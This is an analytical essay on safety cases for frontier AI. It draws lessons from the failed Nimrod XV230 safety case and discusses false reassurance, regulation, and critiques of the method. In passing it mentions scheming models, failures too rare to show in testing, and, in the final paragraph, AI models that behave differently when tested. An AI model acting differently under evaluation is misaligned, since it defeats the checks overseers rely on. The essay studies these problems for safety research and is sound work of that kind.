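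Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Early in November, it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The August statement may still have been true, since it described the situation in July.

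METR could dispute the August report because Anthropic had made a claim about real models on a particular date. A critic can find faults in the debate sketch's reasoning, but the sketch gives no error rate that a measurement could contradict.

However, METR needed the private version to make its criticism. Readers of the public report could see the words "not yet by a factor of 2" but could not tell how close the estimate was. Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

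If Anthropic's next Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and has heavy redactions, the policy requires a full external review. The reviewers must together see every section of the report, have no financial interest in the company, and say publicly whether the redactions affect any of their disagreements with Anthropic.

### Whether anyone has published a completed safety case, and what the law requires

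No developer appears to have published a document that it calls a completed safety case for a frontier model. The nearest exception is the title of a later piece by Sam Bowman, who led the work on Anthropic's pilot, which calls the pilot the "first misalignment safety case". The description is defensible, because the pilot was an argument about real models with evidence and an outside review. But it covered only sabotage, and Anthropic published it as a pilot risk report. Google DeepMind may have written safety cases internally, since its framework requires them for models at a critical level.

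Neither European Union nor California law requires a safety case by name. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks to society. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. Under the Code, a company prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU's AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. This is the core of a safety case.

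The company also has to keep the report up to date. OpenAI says it will revise a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting a model's risks. For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether to update the report. It need not do so if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to another model. The full report goes to the regulator, so the public may see only a summary.

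California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They can comply without using this evidence to argue that the model is safe overall.

The California law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that presented a template as proof that its own model was safe could be breaking the law. The rule applies only to developers, so it would not cover an independent researcher who made the same mistake in a literature review.

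## The Nimrod safety case: an unfinished document accepted as proof

A well-documented example of people treating an unfinished safety case as proof comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod fleet had had a safety case since 2005. After a two-year investigation, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

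Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's executive summary. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that the Review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence offices and borrowed some of its staff from the Ministry. The article still finds no reason to doubt the Review's independence, because of what it concluded and because it was willing to name the people it thought incompetent.

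### The fire

XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops in Helmand province and had just refuelled in mid-air. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes the accident. Within 90 seconds of refuelling, the crew had two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. Within another minute the aircraft lost pressure, and soon afterwards the camera operator saw flames behind the engines on the right-hand side. The pilots sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

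The crew did everything their training required but had no chance of controlling the fire. It had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression. Twelve of the dead were from the RAF, one was a soldier and one was a Royal Marine. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War in 1982.

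Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had to work from photographs and the recording equipment that troops had recovered. Even so, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the cross-feed duct lit the fire. This pipe carried air at about 400 degrees through a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks, and parts of it were exposed.

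Haddon-Cave was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, escaping from a relief valve further forward, running back along the outside of the fuselage and seeping in through the joints. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source, and a coupling damaged by a failed hot-air duct much less likely. The Board of Inquiry had considered the first two equally probable, but Haddon-Cave had new evidence for the overflow.

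If Haddon-Cave was right about the overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken, and the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority repeats his view that it is "at least as likely as not" that no component failed. In his speeches, he calls the accident a pure technical failure, which is accurate only if that term includes bad design. A mechanic checking for worn parts would not have found the fault, because finding it required examining how the fuel and hot-air systems could interact.

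The design had become more dangerous in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, which later did most of the work on the safety case, was the successor to both companies, so its engineers were assessing designs their own firm had inherited.

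### What the safety case got wrong

In September 2002, regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case had begun in April 2001, and it took until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third and decided what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

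The Nimrod safety case listed a fire hazard involving the duct, numbered H73. But much of what it recorded about that part of the aircraft was wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority shows in its manual.

| What the safety case recorded | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such equipment |
| The duct was hot only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight, to supply the extra air-conditioning unit |
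| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| Nothing about fuel from the relief valve reaching the compartment | Fuel had already escaped from this valve during refuelling and re-entered the fuselage further back |

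The estimate for leaks was far too optimistic. If it applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks, which is equivalent to about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. If it applied to each coupling separately, and every aircraft had 500 couplings (an invented number), the fleet would still have had to fly 60,000 hours a year, equivalent to about seven aircraft flying continuously.

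People who worked on the aircraft could have corrected most of this in an afternoon. Flight crews knew that the duct was hot during flight, and mechanics knew how often the couplings leaked. But *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

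Every error in the table made a fire look less likely or less serious. The Authority chose errors that mattered to the accident, so its list cannot show that the whole document was biased in the same direction. But one would expect this pattern from authors who already believed the aircraft was safe.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, had fatally undermined the safety case. The people involved saw the safety case as a way of documenting what they already knew, so it became a form-filling exercise.

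A long record of safe flying is real evidence, but it was weaker than they thought, partly because the RAF had lost Nimrods before. One hit a flock of birds, one stalled too close to the ground, and one crew had to ditch in the sea after a fire they could not put out. These accidents had other causes, but they weakened any general assumption that the aircraft was safe.

The aircraft had also changed. Flights before 1989 gave no information about the permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began using Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The relevant record was therefore much shorter than 30 years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year for 15 years after the change without a fire of this kind. If the true rate was one fire in 50,000 hours, or one every five years, the chance of no such fire in those 15 years would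 still be about one in twenty (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

Haddon-Cave borrows the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people got used to fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s because none had yet led to disaster. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. He wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

### How an unfinished document passed for a finished one

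When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary that Parallel Project Training reprints. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. The Military Aviation Authority gives almost the same figures, 40% open and "over 30%" unclassified, but it took them from the Review, so they are not an independent count.

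The two categories overlap: the fatal hazard, H73, was both open and unclassified. The share of hazards with at least one of the two labels was therefore between 40% and just under 70%, so adding the figures to say that 70% of the work was missing would be wrong. The percentages describe the work as BAE Systems delivered it, before the Ministry's project team began the third phase.

An attentive reader could therefore have noticed from the document itself that it was unfinished. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. He later said that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint presentation "on a warm afternoon".

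QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check. The person it sent to the crucial meeting had not been adequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. The company then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. It had never clarified its role as adviser, and the Ministry's project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

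The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, with too little supervision. It approved the reports without reading them carefully or checking them in any other way. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* treats this as a failure to be an "intelligent customer", one that understands enough of what it buys to question the supplier.

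An independent adviser had signed the manufacturer's analysis and the customer had accepted it, but neither approval meant that anyone outside BAE Systems had read the reports properly.

The project team did the most damage afterwards, when it had to settle the outstanding hazards. It classified H73 as "Tolerable" on a basis that Haddon-Cave calls "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic", and he says the hazard was plainly not tolerable. Classifying it removed the warning that its open status had given to anyone who read the file, although nobody had done the missing analysis.

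The false reassurance seems to have been greatest among the people who managed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave writes that staff from the project team and QinetiQ were "lulled into a false sense of security". The safety case can't have reassured the crews much, since most had never heard of it.

### Would a better safety case have saved the aircraft?

Haddon-Cave was sure that if the safety case's authors had worked with proper skill and care, they would have identified the danger, the Ministry would have dealt with it, and XV230 would not have been lost. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this to support the view that safety cases are crucial, provided people use them effectively.

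The first half of his claim is convincing. The leak records existed, fuel had already re-entered the fuselage, and anyone who looked at the compartment would have seen that it had no fire suppression. The second half is less certain, because the Ministry would also have had to act. But it could have taken the fairly simple measure it took after the accident, when it stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and kept flying them. Haddon-Cave agreed that they were safe to fly. A good safety case would therefore probably have saved the crew, though one accident is little evidence of how often safety cases prevent others.

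The danger existed before anyone required a safety case, so the faulty document did not create it. But it wasted what Haddon-Cave called the best opportunity to find the flaws. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that the document's false claim about fire suppression could also have discouraged people from thinking further about the hazard. This is a plausible guess, but the published findings do not identify anyone who cancelled an inspection because the safety case had reassured them.

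### Blame and replies

Haddon-Cave assigned both BAE Systems and the Ministry's project team "substantial responsibility" for the failure, and QinetiQ "a share" of it. He singled out three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team and two QinetiQ managers for significant criticism.

He criticised BAE Systems most harshly, saying that its work was badly planned and rushed, and that hiding the open hazards raised questions about its ethics. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records the company's first response, that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That was strictly true but irrelevant, because the safety case was wrong about the duct and the fire suppression however the fuel got in.

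The company soon gave a better answer in a statement that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also published. The company admitted failings in how it had applied its internal processes, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised "unreservedly". But the statement does not address the more serious finding, that its staff had deliberately kept the customer uninformed.

Two weeks after the Review appeared, someone at a public lecture asked BAE Systems' chairman, Dick Olver, about it. According to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), Olver replied that the Review had interviewed only 19 of the company's people, and that he would not be blown off course by comments about them. The group, which wants to abolish the arms trade and had protesters outside the lecture, is hardly a neutral source, and it paraphrases Olver instead of quoting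 him.

QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the report before replying in detail and would try to learn from everything in it.

The government apologised on the day the review was published. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), Bob Ainsworth, the defence secretary, accepted that there were "key areas where we have failed in our duty". After a defence review in 1998, the Ministry had gone through years of reorganisation and tried to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave criticised not only the project team but also two successive heads of that organisation, for letting the changes distract people from safety. A former senior RAF officer told him that promotion had once depended on mastering airworthiness, but by 2004 it depended on controlling budgets.

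An internal report in 1998 had warned of this conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying, but the Ministry did too little in response. Haddon-Cave gives examples in a chapter reprinted by UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association, including the lack of any monitoring of trends in fuel leaks. The Nimrod's replacement was also delayed. If it had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

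These pressures help explain why a junior official was managing the safety case and why nobody senior checked it, but they don't explain why BAE Systems concealed the gaps. Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's remark that the Ministry had a "cavalier approach" to safety and blamed its structure, culture and procedures instead.

### "Paper safety" and twelve common faults

The government had also asked Haddon-Cave to examine how safety cases were produced more broadly. He concluded that the military's system for producing them no longer served its purpose and had encouraged "paper safety", documentation that satisfies a procedure without making the equipment safer. He thought this was worse than useless, because people may stop worrying about equipment once its safety is documented in a thick, glossy report.

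He listed twelve faults that he considered common in military safety cases:

1. They are too long and detailed, sometimes because a consultant has to justify an invoice.
2. Their language is obscure.
3. They give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. For older aircraft, the authors dig up design paperwork from decades ago and do little fresh analysis.
5. Project teams routinely hand the work to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft.
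6. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft contribute little or nothing.
7. They cost too much for the risks they deal with.
8. They describe old aircraft as the designers drew them and ignore wear and age.
9. Their authors write them to comply with a rule, and tend to give the answer the customer wants.
10. Auditors check that people followed the process, but not whether the argument is any good.
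11. Their authors try to show that the aircraft is safe, when they should be asking what might make it unsafe.
12. Once finished, they sit on a shelf. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

Other people had complained of similar faults before Haddon-Cave, which suggests he was not generalising from the Nimrod safety case alone, although it had most of them. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A railway inspector told that inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors "tended to chase paper trails". In January 2008, nearly two years before the Review, Tim Kelly published an article on seven traps in writing safety cases, and he thought the biggest might be treating the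 document as the goal. None of them measured how common the faults were, so their complaints do not show how many safety cases are sound.

Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" if people used them properly, but could turn into a "comfort blanket". He had seen some safety case trees run to several yards, and he warned the engineers about them because he worried that authors would work backwards from the claim at the top.

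### What became of "Risk Cases"

To discourage that habit, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes his definition of a Risk Case, a "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels", where ALARP is the Ministry's existing standard, "as low as reasonably practicable". Haddon-Cave was influenced by Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York, who thought authors should argue that "the risks are controlled", because no system is absolutely safe.

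Along with the new name, he proposed that each type of aircraft have a single Risk Case, which the regulator would own and keep up to date for as long as the aircraft flew. The armed forces would stop paying industry to write it, and front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role. He also wanted Risk Cases to be short, clear, proportionate to the risks and easily available to the people who needed them, with little paperwork.

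In December 2009 the Ministry accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations. In a statement headed *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed this and mentioned "a new approach to Safety Cases" among the changes. The Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) as an independent regulator in April 2010, and made named duty holders personally responsible for risks to life. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found in 2012 that most of the new arrangements it had checked were in place, although the MAA had been short of staff since it began.

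The name "Risk Case" did not catch on. The Authority's manual uses the term "Air System Safety Case", and Ministry of Defence guidance for its project teams also keeps the old term.

The Ministry also departed from Haddon-Cave's proposal by making the duty holder who operates the aircraft, rather than the regulator, the owner of its safety case. This seems better, since a regulator that owned the safety case would have to judge its own work. It also makes someone close to the crews responsible for the document, which was one of Haddon-Cave's main aims.

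His criticisms have lasted better than the new name he proposed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the Review's list of shortcomings and traps in an appendix to its guide for inspectors, and the Military Aviation Authority devotes a chapter of its manual to them. But the Authority admits in the same manual that safety cases for military aircraft were "all too often" still stores of evidence with no clear argument connecting it to the claim of safety. Its auditors also found that people did not properly understand how to develop a robust safety case or what to use it for, especially when the armed forces were buying new aircraft.

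## Whether sketches and templates create false reassurance

The Nimrod safety case misled people who were managing a real fleet. A sketch or template for frontier AI describes no real system, so it could do comparable harm only through a longer series of events:

1. Somebody takes the document as evidence about a real model.
2. They become more confident that the model is safe.
3. Because of this they relax a decision or a check, for example by dropping a test.
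4. The model is less safe than they think.

All four of these have to happen for a sketch or template to create false reassurance. There is reasonable evidence that each one can happen, though most of it comes from older industries. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a sketch or template led to all four.

### Taking a sketch as evidence about a model

The best evidence of this mistake is Clymer and colleagues' sentence about scheming, which could leave readers thinking that researchers had already shown that some model does not scheme. A smaller example is in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five AI developers' safety policies by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI likely to end in disaster. They write that Anthropic intended to develop ASL-4 standards and later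 published "preliminary sketches of these standards". They seem to mean Roger Grosse's post, which sketched arguments, not standards, and which Grosse said was not an official plan. So even critics looking for overconfidence made a sketch sound more official than it was, though they kept the word "preliminary" and did not treat the sketch as evidence about any Claude model.

The obvious objection to concerns about false reassurance is that no government or developer is known to have treated a sketch or template as a completed safety case. The people who read papers about safety case notation are the least likely to confuse a template with a finished case. Engineers may also rarely use templates. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found very few reports of engineers reusing argument patterns, particularly between organisations. They attribute this mainly to how few people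 publish their experiences, though, so reuse may be more common than it appears.

The objection is fairly convincing for researchers, but weaker for a minister or a company director, who will probably hear about a sketch secondhand and never open the paper.

### Gaining confidence without learning anything

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for cases in which safety work gives people unwarranted assurance. They identify it in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

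Tim Kelly's 2008 article on safety case traps, which Haddon-Cave summarised in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, suggests that diagrams can create false reassurance. In the trap Kelly called "the illusion of pictures", complicated, coloured diagrams dazzle both the people who draw them and the people who look at them. The number of boxes in a diagram does not indicate the quality of the argument. Haddon-Cave himself warned of the "false comfort in complexity". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes people accepting a safety case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it.

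These are the opinions of experienced people, and none of them measured the effect. Researchers could measure it cheaply by giving one group of officials a description of an AI model, giving another group the same description with a blank template attached, and asking both how safe they think the model is. A higher safety rating from the second group would be false reassurance, because a blank template adds no evidence about the model.

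In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which presents the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues write that even imperfect safety cases should make reasoning about releases more rigorous, and that this can improve the confidence of developers, governments and the public in claims about safety. That would be a good result if a developer had filled in the template and the tests had gone well. But more rigorous reasoning should sometimes make people less confident, which they do not mention in that passage.

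Reading a sketch properly can make someone less confident that AI systems can be shown to be safe. The debate sketch, for example, explicitly leaves open how to get evidence for one of its central claims. A reader who had assumed that AI companies already knew how to prove an agent honest would finish the paper less sure of it. False reassurance is therefore mostly a danger for people who see only the title, the diagram or somebody's summary.

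### Relaxing a decision or a check

Unwarranted confidence does harm only when it changes what somebody does, so a small mistake matters most when the decision is already close. Suppose an official orders an outside test of every model unless she is at least 95% sure that it is safe. If a template wrongly raises her confidence from 80% to 85%, she still orders the test, but if it raises her confidence from 94% to 96%, she does not.

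The Nimrod project team acted on unjustified confidence when it classified the fatal hazard as tolerable without the analysis to support it. In AI, no one is known to have dropped a test of a model because of a safety case sketch.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* that an AI company very likely wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good safety case. If he is right, a misleading document wouldn't change the company's decision either, because the company would release the model anyway. The document could still falsely reassure regulators, customers and the company's own staff.

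*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post that collects experts' views, quotes Greenblatt's related concern that some researchers are building tests that could go into a safety case if the results were good, but wouldn't change anyone's actions if the results were bad. Such tests can reassure people without making them more cautious when the results are bad.

Safety can also suffer without anybody feeling reassured. Habli and colleagues point out that a safety case always costs money, which probably comes out of some other safety activity. A sketch takes a few researchers' time, which is little compared with the £400,000 spent on the Nimrod safety case, but few people can do this research. Joshua Clymer, who has written several of the main papers on AI safety cases, says in the same collection of views that ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company would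 probably be more useful than helping the company write safety cases.

### Being wrong about the model

A poorly supported belief can still be true. If the model is harmless, dropping a check does no damage that time, although people may get into the habit of dropping checks.

There is good reason to think developers could overestimate a model's safety. Collman and colleagues argue that tests show the least a model can do, but that several companies' policies treat the results as the most it can do. They also reprint sentences from the policies with the missing qualifications added in braces. Where Anthropic had written that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they inserted "we believe". The exercise is slightly pedantic, but it shows how a company's judgement can read like a fact. Judgements written in a template's boxes can be misread in the same way.

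Clymer raises the problem of failures too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tested it in 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous behavior. If customers had ten million conversations with it every day, it would behave dangerously in about 100 of them.

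All this is a reason to doubt tests of real models, whether or not anyone has published a sketch. Clymer also says that thinking about safety cases led to both the discovery of the problem and a possible solution, which is to use a variety of AI models whose faults are unlikely to coincide. So this work helped at least one researcher notice a danger, although critics suspect it of hiding dangers.

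### The critics' case

Most of the critics worry more about the people who write safety cases than about those who read them. Feakins and colleagues, like Kelly, belong to a group of University of York engineers and lawyers who want people to use safety cases better, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubts the method itself.

Feakins and colleagues write that work on safety cases for frontier AI "could inadvertently fall into the trap of 'paper safety'" because the arguments focus on the moment of release. By then a developer can no longer change how the model was made, so the safety case records decisions it could have influenced earlier. For example, a company worried about biological weapons can consider what to leave out of the training data only before training. By release, it has to rely on teaching the model to refuse, which works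 imperfectly, and on further safeguards around the model.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a paper by Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, which in their reading implies that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation running it. This seems right, because when nobody can fully inspect a model, a great deal depends on the people who decide what to do about a strange test result.

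But the complaint about timing doesn't fit sketches well. A sketch about a future model is written years before the model exists, and the debate sketch influenced what AISI chose to research. The complaint makes more sense as a prediction about developers who use these documents as patterns. If a sketch covers only the tests before release, a company that copies it may never ask what it should have done differently during training.

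Habli is an author of both this criticism and the 2020 paper. In that paper, Habli and colleagues dismissed a similar complaint, that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, as resting on a false premise. The two positions are compatible because the 2020 paper was about established industries. Together they suggest that the fault lies in how AI researchers have adopted safety cases, and that it can be fixed.

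Leveson (2011) raises a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. The paper defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so someone asked to write one has the conclusion before collecting the evidence. Richard Hawkins warns in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* of confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached and tend to ignore the rest. Hawkins adds that leaving the safety case to the end makes this worse, because by then there is more pressure to show that the system is safe.

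Leveson suggested in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, that regulators could instead require engineers to follow a specific process, so that the engineers don't choose which information the regulator sees. Andrew Rae, co-author of the paper on probative blindness, summed up another of her concerns in the same discussion, which was that the regulator may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence and stop acting as their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf don't suffer from this bias "in spades". The question was fair, but Leveson could answer that those engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules, as she prefers.

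Her alternative, a required process, would be hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody yet knows a series of steps that reliably produces a safe model at that level of capability. People can also follow a process only on paper, as witnesses told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

Leveson's paper makes the more dramatic claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, which the US Chemical Safety Board published on its website, calls this a "bold statement". Comparing industries cannot show whether safety cases are to blame, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway and governments tend to require safety cases where the danger is greatest. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, found little good evidence for or against them, but accepted confirmation bias as a credible criticism.

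The best-known trap Kelly described is "shelf-ware", a safety case "so inaccessible or unapproachable that we are happy never to refer to it again". This is dangerous for an aircraft, which ages and changes while the document stays the same, but a forgotten sketch is harmless. An outdated template, as the cyber template now is for the leading models, does harm only when somebody fills it in without checking whether its assumptions still hold. Two other traps he described are more relevant. He warned about routine safety cases made up of a "parade of detail" that never becomes a convincing argument, and a template makes those easier to produce. He also thought that organisations too often had people who could build a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

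### Greenblatt's alternative

Greenblatt thinks that trying to write a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers" at AI companies, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. Companies would also want the document to make them look good. He would prefer them to publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and places where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. These reports would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

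Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt in support and report him as saying that safety cases are not useful, but his position is milder. He writes that developers "should plausibly try to write a safety case" and include it in the risk report for others to criticise. He also thinks developers should say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that calling the document a risk report would hardly make its authors more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives this objection some support. The public version sounded more reassuring about the pace of AI research than the private one, although it also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment.

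Greenblatt himself gives another counterargument, which is that evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse and companies can avoid looking for more. If a company has to make a safety case and cannot, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, whereas a company that only has to report evidence of danger, and has little, will seem free to carry on. A risk report that contains little evidence of danger can therefore give false reassurance.

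He answers that companies would just write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to make anyone act. He had argued earlier, in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, that a convincing case for very powerful AI might have to put the total existential risk from a company, over its lifetime, below about 0.25%. The underlying disagreement is political. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters a lot when a regulator can refuse permission. If nobody has that power, an honest list of dangers is probably more useful than a weak argument that there are none.

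### The case for writing the argument down

Developers already rely on unwritten inability arguments, so Goemans and colleagues think that spelling them out can reveal exactly where people disagree. An unwritten assumption can still make people confident, but it is harder to challenge.

Criticism of the cyber template shows that gaps in an argument are easier to find when the argument is laid out in full. One complaint by Feakins and colleagues is that the template supports its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. They could see the missing step because the template's diagram has a place for it. Barrett and colleagues found further weaknesses in the same part of the template. There would have been much less to criticise if Goemans and colleagues had written only that developers should monitor for new attacks.

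A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, another discussion on the engineers' mailing list, argues that some confirmation bias is inevitable when people set out to demonstrate safety, and that making their reasons explicit helps counter it. The contributor concedes that "that's not proper use of safety cases" is becoming a weak defence because people so often write the argument afterwards.

Hawkins proposes to address this by changing how people write the argument. His example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which Hawkins treats as a proposal to investigate rather than an assumption. The writers must look for challenges to each level of the argument before adding the next. AI researchers already do some of this. Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters, and the imaginary developer in Balesni and colleagues' paper on scheming abandons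 two of its arguments.

Feakins and colleagues accept that the AI researchers are not trying to produce documents that merely confirm what a developer wants to hear, and they praise the rigour of the testing methods. But good intentions only partly protect against confirmation bias, because people who have it are usually unaware of it.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "still little clarity" on what safety cases for frontier AI would look like. Sketches have since made this much clearer, but mostly for people who write them or study them closely. False reassurance is mainly a risk for people who do neither. A template could help its writers think more clearly and still falsely reassure a busy official.

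### How far the Nimrod comparison holds

Haddon-Cave blamed the Nimrod crash on a badly prepared safety case, not on the use of safety cases, but people sometimes cite the crash as evidence against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so, but it goes too far in stating that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash.

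The table compares the main features of the Nimrod case with sketches and similar documents, and with developers' reports on their actual models.

| Nimrod | Sketches, templates and hypothetical examples | Reports on actual models |
|---|---|---|
| People assumed beforehand that the aircraft was safe | Authors argue towards safety, but about an imagined system | The company wants to use or sell the model, and its earlier models have caused no catastrophe |
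| BAE Systems kept quiet about how many hazards were open | Authors usually publish the gaps, but people who cite them may not | Authors list limitations, but redact some of the evidence |
| The people who approved the reports had not read them properly | Nobody has to approve anything | Company executives approve; outsiders review some sections |
| The document was wrong about a real aircraft | There is no real system to be wrong about | The report could be wrong about a real model |
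| The RAF kept flying the aircraft | Nobody is known to have relied on one | The company uses the model, and so may millions of customers |

Someone who has used chatbots for years without seeing a disaster may assume they are "safe anyway", as people assumed of the Nimrod, and read any safety document as a formality. But a good record is weaker evidence of safety once the product has changed, as the Nimrod had, and AI developers change their products far more often than the RAF did.

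Open items can go unnoticed in both fields. BAE Systems concealed them, whereas a writer who described the debate sketch as a working safety case would probably have overlooked its blank evidence box through carelessness. The last reader in the chain might be equally misinformed in both cases, but in the second could find the blank box by opening the paper.

A serious mistake in the debate sketch is less dangerous than one in the Nimrod safety case, which described aircraft that people were flying in. The sketch's mistake would endanger nobody until a developer built an agent and relied on the same reasoning. It is also much easier to correct while the argument is still a research paper.

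Errors in a safety case are harder to catch for AI than for the Nimrod. The Nimrod's crews and mechanics could have corrected the document from long experience, but nobody has comparable experience with a newly released model. Unlike a fuel coupling, some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested.

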